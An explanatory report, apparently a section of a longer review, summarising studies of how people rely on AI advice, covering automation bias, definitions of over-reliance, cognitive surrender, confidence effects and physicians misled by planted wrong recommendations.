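The evidence is suggestive, but it has serious weaknesses:

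- **The main effect is uncertain.** The estimated extra benefit when working with AI was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26. Under some other reasonable statistical assumptions, the interval included zero. A stricter definition, which left out friendly remarks such as "hello" and "thanks", gave a clearer result.
- **The ratings explain little.** Their correlation with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.
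- **The researchers scored theory of mind from the prompts themselves.** A prompt with useful context will tend to get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the assistant knew. The researchers controlled for length, spelling and other features, but these are crude measures of how good a prompt is.
- **The study was observational.** Nobody tried to improve participants' theory of mind to see whether their results improved too.

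The questions were also multiple choice and the AI models were old. Selecting or training people based on these ratings would be premature.

People's opinions of their own skill may not be a good guide either. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, asked 85 people to use GPT-4o to find ways to cut a household's energy bills. Groups with different self-rated knowledge of energy and AI differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, about what chance alone would produce. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Most participants wrote short prompts, with a median length of 16.2 words.

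### When the advice only goes one way

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which people received AI advice but could not reply to it. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, while the others saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and, in most cases, an explanation before answering.

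| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

On average, people with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it.

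The average gain therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the effects on book reviews stayed the same, the gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell from 84% to about 63%. People might become more careful if they noticed more mistakes, but a test with a fairly accurate AI would not show whether they would.

Participants also gained only part of the possible benefit. If they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise done as well as people working alone, they would have outperformed the better of human and AI by a larger margin. They achieved 38% of that margin on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the law school test. The law school test had only 20 questions, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold up with different ones.

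Riedl and Weidmann contrast these losses with the gains people made in conversation, even on questions the AI model could not solve by itself. They conclude that conversation brings benefits that one-way advice does not. That is plausible, since a user who can ask for the reasoning has more chances to spot a mistake. But the comparison is not quite fair. In the older experiment, the AI's displayed answer was definitely wrong on the questions where people lost out, while in the chat data, "could not solve" only meant that the model was usually wrong. The tasks and AI systems also differed.

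### Why one study found losses and the other found gains

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study did much worse than the models they were using did alone, while participants in Riedl and Weidmann's study did better with the models than either did alone. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the model can't be the main explanation for the difference.

Having to decide what information to include probably made a large difference. A multiple-choice question contains all the facts needed to answer it, and a user can paste it into the chat. Riedl and Weidmann measured how far each prompt departed from the question's original wording. Replies were much worse when people changed more, and this association was stronger than the one for theory of mind (−0.72 compared with 0.27). Copying the whole question often worked very well. In the medical trial, participants had to describe a situation in their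 own words and choose which details to include. Real patients have an even harder task, because nobody has written out their symptoms for them.

This explains why the models never received some information, but not why participants so often failed to use a relevant condition after a model had named it.

**The form of the answer** may explain some of that failure. When a question lists four options, a user only has to match the assistant's conclusion to one of them. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which of several conditions to write down without a list of options. If this matters, they should have scored closer to the models alone when choosing a course of action, which was a multiple-choice question. The gap was only about 12 points on that question, compared with at least 60 on naming conditions. However, the models alone also scored lower on the multiple-choice question,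 which left less room for a gap, and participants still did no better than the control group.

**The studies also used different baselines.** Riedl and Weidmann's participants worked alone before they got an assistant, while the control group in the medical trial could use search engines and health websites. An assistant can be better than no help and still be no better than a good website, so some of the findings only appear to conflict.

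The difference in how the studies scored success made the medical models look especially good. Their answers counted as correct if they named any relevant condition, which was easier with a long list. The medical models also scored 94.9%, which left people almost no room to improve on them, while GPT-4o's 71% on the multiple-choice questions left plenty.

With GPT-4o, participants switched from wrong answers to right ones almost as often in moral reasoning (26% of questions) as in mathematics (29%), though moral questions have no calculation to check. These results offer little support for the idea that people can check mathematics but not a diagnosis.

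The studies differ in all these ways, so they can't show how much each one contributes. I suspect the missing information and the different comparison groups matter most. The tenant with the deposit dispute is closer to the patients than to the people answering multiple-choice questions, because only she has the facts, nobody has given her a complete question to paste, and she could have consulted a tenants' advice website instead.

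### How far the assistant can do the asking

An assistant can ask clarifying questions to get missing information before it commits to an answer. This could help when users don't know what to include, because a patient doesn't need to know that sudden onset matters if the assistant asks about it. The potential benefit is large. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one they finally accepted.

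In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to vague opening messages. One message read "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The patient mentioned only in later messages that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a potentially life-threatening combination. In 9 of 12 conversations, spanning four cases and three models, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies asked questions, but often after advice that might lead a patient to stop reading.

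A short instruction to ask first about urgent symptoms reduced the number from 9 to 0. But the models still did not always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, none of them asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. The demonstration was small, had no human users, and ran each case only once under each condition. It suggests that developers can easily change when a model asks questions, but that getting it to ask the decisive one is harder.

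Models showed similar weaknesses in other tests. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations with somewhat older models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, and 40% failed because the model kept hedging after gathering enough evidence. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models often neglected patients' medical history, and nearly all of them mishandled unclear answers more than 90% of the time.

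*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that giving models more medical information reduced errors overall but left problems where the patient's condition was still unclear. Giving them the complete procedure made six of the seven models more likely to move on too soon.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise an evaluation that made models choose from fixed options and did not let them ask questions. They found that five newer models did better when given messages like those a patient would write.

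Even good questions can have an unwelcome effect on the person answering them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task had three firm requirements. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the others straight away. The researchers had prepared the answers so that each participant saw one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

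For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. It would then follow the user's stated preference and recommend a lock for self-installation, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and the task required installation within one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
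| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt need to double-check (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones, but were about as good as the other group at telling them apart. The gap in acceptance between correct and wrong answers was 24 points with questions and 22 without.

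Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant picked between the possible preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes unrelated to mistakes. Participants pointed out the planted mistake in 30% of answers, down from 38%, but this difference could be due to chance.

More worryingly, people who answered questions pointed out only 23% of the mistakes in the parts of the answer those questions had covered, compared with 37% in the other parts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. People may also have relaxed because those parts matched their preferences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

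Clarifying questions can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough mistakes. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, they would have to cut the number of wrong answers by more than 25% before users accepted fewer wrong answers overall. Questions about missing facts, such as the tenant's country, might easily do that, but questions about preferences might not, because an assistant can learn what a user wants and still overlook a deadline. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of mistakes in advance, so they measured how questions affect people's checking but not how many mistakes the questions prevent.

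## When reliance on AI becomes over-reliance

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two clarifying questions made people accept more of an assistant's right answers and more of its wrong ones. Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on how the term is defined, and researchers use several conflicting definitions.

### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output, while trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. A traveller may distrust a translation app and still use it at a pharmacy counter because nobody there speaks her language. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on a system.

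If an answer is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, there are four cases:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **The user rejects** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell right output from wrong and to accept or reject it accordingly. A single decision can't demonstrate this ability. Someone who accepts ten answers in a row from an assistant that happens to be right each time has made ten correct decisions but may still lack it.

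In this table, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, whether or not the person was careless. The tenant with the deposit dispute might check a citation against an outdated printed copy of the housing act and accept a wrong answer despite her care.

Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as over-reliance when someone hands over a decision they should have kept. A manager who lets an assistant choose which of two employees to dismiss may have made this mistake even if the choice is sound, a case the table does not cover.

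### Where automation bias came from

Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called it misuse and distinguished it from disuse, the neglect of automation. In the same decade, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. They described two errors it can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

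In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave false instructions on six others. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate but the aid might not be.

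Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions. But they handled 83.0 of the 88 ordinary events correctly, compared with 71.9 for the unaided group, and they scored higher overall, by 88.7 to 83.7. (The unaided total only adds up if that group got full marks for the six false instructions, which it never received, so the comparison already charges the aid for those errors.)

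The aid therefore prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. It would have no net benefit if each error it caused did 1.8 times as much harm as each one it prevented.

The aided students made mistakes by following the aid even though they underrated it, so excessive trust doesn't easily explain the errors. They estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

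Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency and cognitive offloading. The tenant shows automation bias if she asks an assistant how long her landlord has to return the deposit and never opens the tenancy agreement on her desk. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. She shows it if an agent handles her emails to the landlord, the first week's emails are fine, and she gets busy and stops reading them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

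Cognitive offloading is deliberate and limited. For example, a tenant has an AI assistant add up her landlord's deductions, then checks whether the total makes sense. Her judgement of the result distinguishes offloading from cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny as if it were one's own conclusion.

These terms describe what the person does or fails to do, but over-reliance also depends on whether the output was wrong. If the assistant gave the tenant the right deadline, she still showed automation bias but came to no harm.

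### Why agreement is the wrong measure

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but people can agree with an AI without relying on it. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, a user working alone gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 63 questions (0.9 × 0.7 × 100), so a user who never looks at the AI's answers will still agree with at least 63 of them.

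Many experimenters ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this design. This design lets researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer, but the count doesn't separate switches that correct a mistake from those that introduce one.

Two separate rates are more informative: how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Riedl and Weidmann used such a pair to show that their participants were not just following a fixed habit. When people become more willing to accept the AI's answers, the first rate can rise and the second fall, even if their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed.

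In the experiment with clarifying questions, the questions mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Researchers therefore need to report results for both kinds of answer. A reader who saw only one set would conclude either that clarifying questions cure under-reliance, from the right answers, or that they cause over-reliance, from the wrong ones.

Researchers haven't settled on a common measure of over-reliance, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed looked only at whether the final answer was right, given the AI's advice. By that method, someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Another ten used the two rates. The remaining two used a scheme in which switching from a wrong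 answer to the AI's right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance", though many people would call that taking good advice.

### One hundred questions

In the 100-question example, accepting means using the AI's answer, and rejecting means using one's own instead. The table shows the expected results of five ways of relying on the AI.

| What the user does | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected | Final score |
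|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 30 answers at random | 7 | 27 | 84 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Rejects 6 wrong answers and 2 right ones | 4 | 2 | 93.6 |
| Rejects only the 10 wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The user who accepts every answer over-relies whenever the AI is wrong, but still scores 90. Rejecting answers at random reduces her over-reliance but lowers her score by six points, to 84, because most of the answers she rejects were right and her own replacements are less accurate. The selective user rejects only eight answers and gets 70% of those right herself, which adds 5.6 to the 88 right answers she accepted, for a score of 93.6.

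If she rejects r right answers and w wrong ones, her score is 90 − 0.3r + 0.7w. Rejecting answers therefore raises her score only when the share of wrong answers among those she rejects exceeds her own error rate of 30%. Since 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, she has to find errors at more than three times the rate she would by rejecting answers at random. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, she would have to find them at more than fifteen times the random rate. Rejecting answers out of general suspicion lowers her score more as AI systems improve.

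Suspicion that leads to checking is different, because it takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them, and let them consult any other source. Over-reliance and under-reliance both persisted. Some people always checked, and others never did. Yazan and colleagues describe constant checking as a form of under-reliance, but by this report's definitions it is under-reliance only if the person then rejects a right answer.

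Their chatbot was also wrong half the time, as AI systems in such experiments often are by design. With an AI that gets 50 questions right, the user in the example would do better to reject all its answers and score 70. Experiments like this can show how people handle errors, but not how suspicious a user should be of an assistant that is usually right.

The example also assumes that the user's errors are independent of the AI's. The two may make the same mistakes, for instance because both have picked up a popular misconception about deposits. Suppose the user still gets 70 questions right overall, but only one of the ten that the AI gets wrong. The selective user's score then falls from 93.6 to about 90.1, because she still rejects six of the AI's wrong answers but replaces nearly all of them with wrong answers of her own. She would probably also find the AI's errors harder to spot.

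Some errors also do more harm than others. If one of the AI's ten wrong answers would do more than about 30 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, even rejecting answers at random is better than accepting them all, because it gives the user a 21% chance of avoiding that error. This assumes that her other mistakes are all ordinary. She would do much better to check the questions where a mistake could be grave and accept the rest.

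### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people under-rely on it. Yet in studies of individual decisions, most of the loss often comes from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this contradiction to a definition of reliance that mixes up how much people rely on an AI with how well they choose when to rely on it.

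They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its answer differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

They compare the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the one of the two answers with the better expected result. That decision-maker's level of reliance is the appropriate one, so a person who relies more than that over-relies, and a person who relies less under-relies. These terms describe a policy here, but single decisions in the table of four cases.

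The gap between the person's score and the ideal score then splits into two parts. Reliance loss is what the rational decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the person does. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

In the 100-question example, only the AI is right on 27 questions and only the user is right on 7. Both are wrong on another 3, where the choice makes no difference. If the available information is enough to tell these cases apart, the ideal is to follow the AI on 27 of the 34 questions where only one of them is right, or 79%, and score 97. A user who always follows the AI scores 90, and the 7 points by which she falls short of the ideal are all reliance loss.

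A user who follows the AI on 79% of those questions but picks them at random has exactly the right reliance level, yet she scores only about 86. Her entire 11-point shortfall is discrimination loss. Unless she learns to tell the cases apart, she should follow the AI every time. The best reliance level for a real person therefore depends on how well they can tell the cases apart.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from the older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this accounted for very little of their shortfall, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. The main analysis uses a demanding standard, because its ideal decision-maker learns from the same answers used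 for scoring, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers, so participants had almost nothing to gain from judging case by case whether to follow the AI.

### When no answer is simply right

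People seldom accept or reject all of a language model's output. A tenant might keep the structure of a letter the model drafted, delete one citation and still think about the dispute in the model's terms. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose judging over-reliance by outcomes. By their definition, a person over-relies if they rely on the model and don't achieve what they wanted.

This works better for the letter, but it makes over-reliance partly a matter of luck. The tenant has over-relied if she follows advice that is right 99 times in 100 and hers is the hundredth case, while a reckless user who gets a good result has not. Outcomes across many cases are a fairer test of how someone works than one outcome is of a single decision.

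Some tasks have no correct outcome. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports a study in which 47 people wrote about an O. Henry short story, sometimes with AI suggestions that the researchers had vetted for accuracy. People who saw a finished AI response wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent call this adoption and don't treat it as over-reliance in itself, because writers may want their text to resemble a good one. Someone answering a routine query from an insurer probably wants that, but someone writing to find out what she thinks of the story probably doesn't, even if every sentence she borrows is true.

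### Whether the person would endorse it

Judging whether reliance on AI is appropriate therefore requires two standards. A way of relying on AI meets the accuracy standard if it gives better results than the person's realistic alternatives, with errors weighted by the harm they do. It meets the endorsement standard if the person would approve of it on reflection, given what they want to learn or remain able to do.

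*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, treats reliance as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of a user who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the user has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

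Askell and colleagues also compare healthy dependence on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people do without being able to verify much of what they learn. Such trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable enough and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Reliance on AI can meet both conditions and still fail the endorsement standard, as when someone gets excellent answers to exercises they meant to do themselves.

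The endorsement standard has its own problems. An assistant usually has to guess from a few messages what a user would endorse, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Anthropic also earns money from use of Claude, which gives it a reason to assume endorsement too readily. Users can misjudge their own interests too, since they may not notice that an ability is fading and may stop missing it once it has gone.

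### A student, a pilot and a patient

Suppose a student has 100 statistics exercises, and she would get 70 right while the assistant would get 90. If only the accuracy of her homework mattered, she should copy all the assistant's answers. But the teacher already has the answers, and the exercises are useful only as practice. If she will later sit an exam without the assistant, the accuracy standard also counts against copying, as long as it is applied to the exam rather than the homework.

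Without an exam, whether a student would endorse copying depends on her aims. A future researcher would probably regret it, but a historian on a compulsory course may be content never to calculate a standard deviation by hand, and could endorse it. The assistant can't tell these two students apart if both only paste in the exercise. The answer also depends on when the student reflects, because she may approve of copying the night before a deadline and regret it a year later.

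A pilot whose autopilot flies routine legs more steadily than she does may still get better results over her career by flying some of them by hand, if her skill fades without practice, because she has to take over when the autopilot fails. Judged one flight at a time, leaving the autopilot on is always the better choice. Counting the rare failures as well removes much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and keeping a skill.

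A pilot might be happy to let her manual flying decline, but her own endorsement isn't enough, because her passengers would bear much of the risk. When other people depend on a skill, they have a claim on whether the person keeps it, so the reliance has to be something they could endorse too.

A person with no doctor nearby should compare an AI assistant with what she would otherwise do. An assistant that is worse than a doctor may still be much better than her own guess, and refusing to use it would then be under-reliance. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using the 2024 models were no better at choosing a course of action than people using search engines and health websites, so if she has an internet connection, she should compare the assistant with those.

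She may struggle to tell good medical advice from bad, but she can consider the harm each mistake could do. Wrongly being told to go to hospital would mean a long journey, whereas wrongly being told to stay at home could kill her. She therefore has reason to follow a warning readily and to check a second source before acting on reassurance.

She might well endorse relying on the assistant as the best option available to someone without a doctor, but a health ministry couldn't use her endorsement as a reason not to provide a doctor.

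## Why people accept wrong answers with confidence

A patient with no doctor nearby has little chance of spotting bad medical advice, but people also accept wrong answers they could easily check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a study in which people answered questions that took only a little arithmetic to check. When they asked a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted it about three times in four.

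### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, people have to find the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The right answer is five cents. Many people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

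Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could use it as much or as little as they liked. They did not know that hidden instructions controlled its answer to each question. About half the time, at random, it gave the right answer, and otherwise it gave the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it consulted it on just over half of the questions. In the third experiment, all 450 people could use the chatbot on every question but one. Some earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right.

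| | First experiment | Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | Third experiment, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if they asked | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they asked | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

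In the first experiment, people scored 14 points lower with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. Simple copying would produce almost exactly these scores. Suppose people got the usual 46% right when they ignored the chatbot. Suppose also that when they consulted it, they were right only if they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Overall accuracy would be about 71% with right advice and 32% with wrong advice.

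The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. The share of right advice followed plus the share of wrong advice rejected would total 100% for someone who followed right and wrong advice equally often. It was 108% without the bonus and feedback and 135% with them. Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which is a good reason to trust it less.

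In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. But the limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Accuracy seems to have fallen because people had less time to find the right answer themselves and because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong.

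### Surrender, or just following advice?

Shaw and Nave explain their results by extending the familiar distinction between fast intuition (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). They add a System 3, the external, artificial reasoning that people can now draw on.

In Shaw and Nave's theory, offloading differs from surrender in what the person thinks between reading the output and using it. Their experiments mainly recorded what people asked and answered, which is only indirect evidence of what they were thinking. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following the advice as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and then answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still answered wrongly.

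These categories don't fit the paper's definitions well. They count someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully but misses the mistake as having surrendered, and someone who ignores the explanation and does the sum alone as having offloaded, even though she handed nothing over. They don't count copying a right answer without reading it, which is surrender by the paper's own definition.

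Many people would also have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot. Suppose the people who consulted it in the first experiment would have got 46% of those questions right alone, like the group without it. When the chatbot was wrong, they rejected only 20% of its answers, so they got at most 20% right. The advice therefore made them miss at least 26 of every 46 questions they would have got right. But much of the 80% follow rate may come from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. The experimenters didn't ask for people's own answers first, so they can't separate these people from those the chatbot misled.

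Participants rejected far more wrong advice when they had a bonus and feedback, which is some evidence that they could have checked more than they did. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often. These results suggest that many participants made little effort to check, but they don't show that anyone had stopped thinking.

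In an interview, The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave named two signs of surrender: people do worse than they would without the AI, and they are more confident. Any adviser that people trust too much could produce both signs. "Surrender" is one interpretation of data in which people followed wrong advice. Other researchers have adopted the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, treats a pattern in what the students retained as the "behavioral signature" of surrender.

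### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

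Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. In the first experiment, those without AI did this on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used saved wrong answers instead. In that experiment, the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The remaining three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer.

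| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

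In the fourth experiment, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the results were much the same.

Financial incentives made people consult the AI less (4.53 times out of six in the fourth experiment, compared with 5.27 without incentives) and get more answers right. But they barely reversed the drop in "I don't know" answers. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and people who used the AI were far below that. In the fourth experiment, they would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

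Someone who has just looked up an answer in an encyclopedia has less reason to say "I don't know", so a fall in that response is not a bad sign in itself. The fall in accuracy is more worrying because it shows that some people gave up answers that would have counted as right.

Lenient scoring may exaggerate that loss. Marcoccia and colleagues accepted "a car" as the answer to which vehicle a character drives, and "green" for the question about the turtle. A person without AI could be marked right for a vague guess, while a person who copied the model's specific but wrong "Fiat 500" presumably could not. Some of the answers that people gave up may have been lucky guesses.

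### More confident, whether right or wrong

In the third film experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was offered, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people with AI were right about a third as often. Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in their first experiment, from 65.3 to 77.0. The rise did not reliably shrink for people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In their third experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

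They were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt more confident. Among answers given with the chatbot available, each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. Users can therefore learn a little from their own doubts, but feeling sure after reading an AI's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

People also misjudge their overall results. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to ask ChatGPT about each question at least once before answering. They got 12.98 right on average, and nobody got more than 16, but their average estimate was 16.50.

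The AI improved people's scores, since an earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged only 9.45 on the same questions without it. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which also covers a second experiment, reports that most users rarely asked more than once per question, and that participants were promised extra money for judging their own performance accurately.

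Much of this overconfidence seems to have been about the AI. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17 or 18 questions right, about four more than it did. They rated their own result slightly below that, and they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT. But AI did not create all of the overconfidence, since participants also thought they would have got 11.61 right without it, about two more than the earlier sample had managed.

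Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues also conclude, from a statistical model, that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of weak performers to overestimate themselves most. In the raw figures, however, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its result by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by only 1.7. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, so the study had little variation in performance with which to test for the effect.

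### Doctors who get wrong advice

Professionals also miss many of an AI's mistakes, although they have more knowledge to help catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

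Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap that widened to 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

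In the three cases with wrong advice, the doctors' first choice was right about 62% of the time, assuming that advice did not affect the other cases, so they resisted many of the errors or never saw them. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that these doctors would have done better with no AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, repeated the set-up with 72 doctors and a newer model, GPT-5.1. All the doctors could see the wrong recommendations, but those who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher, which suggests that the others missed errors they could have caught.

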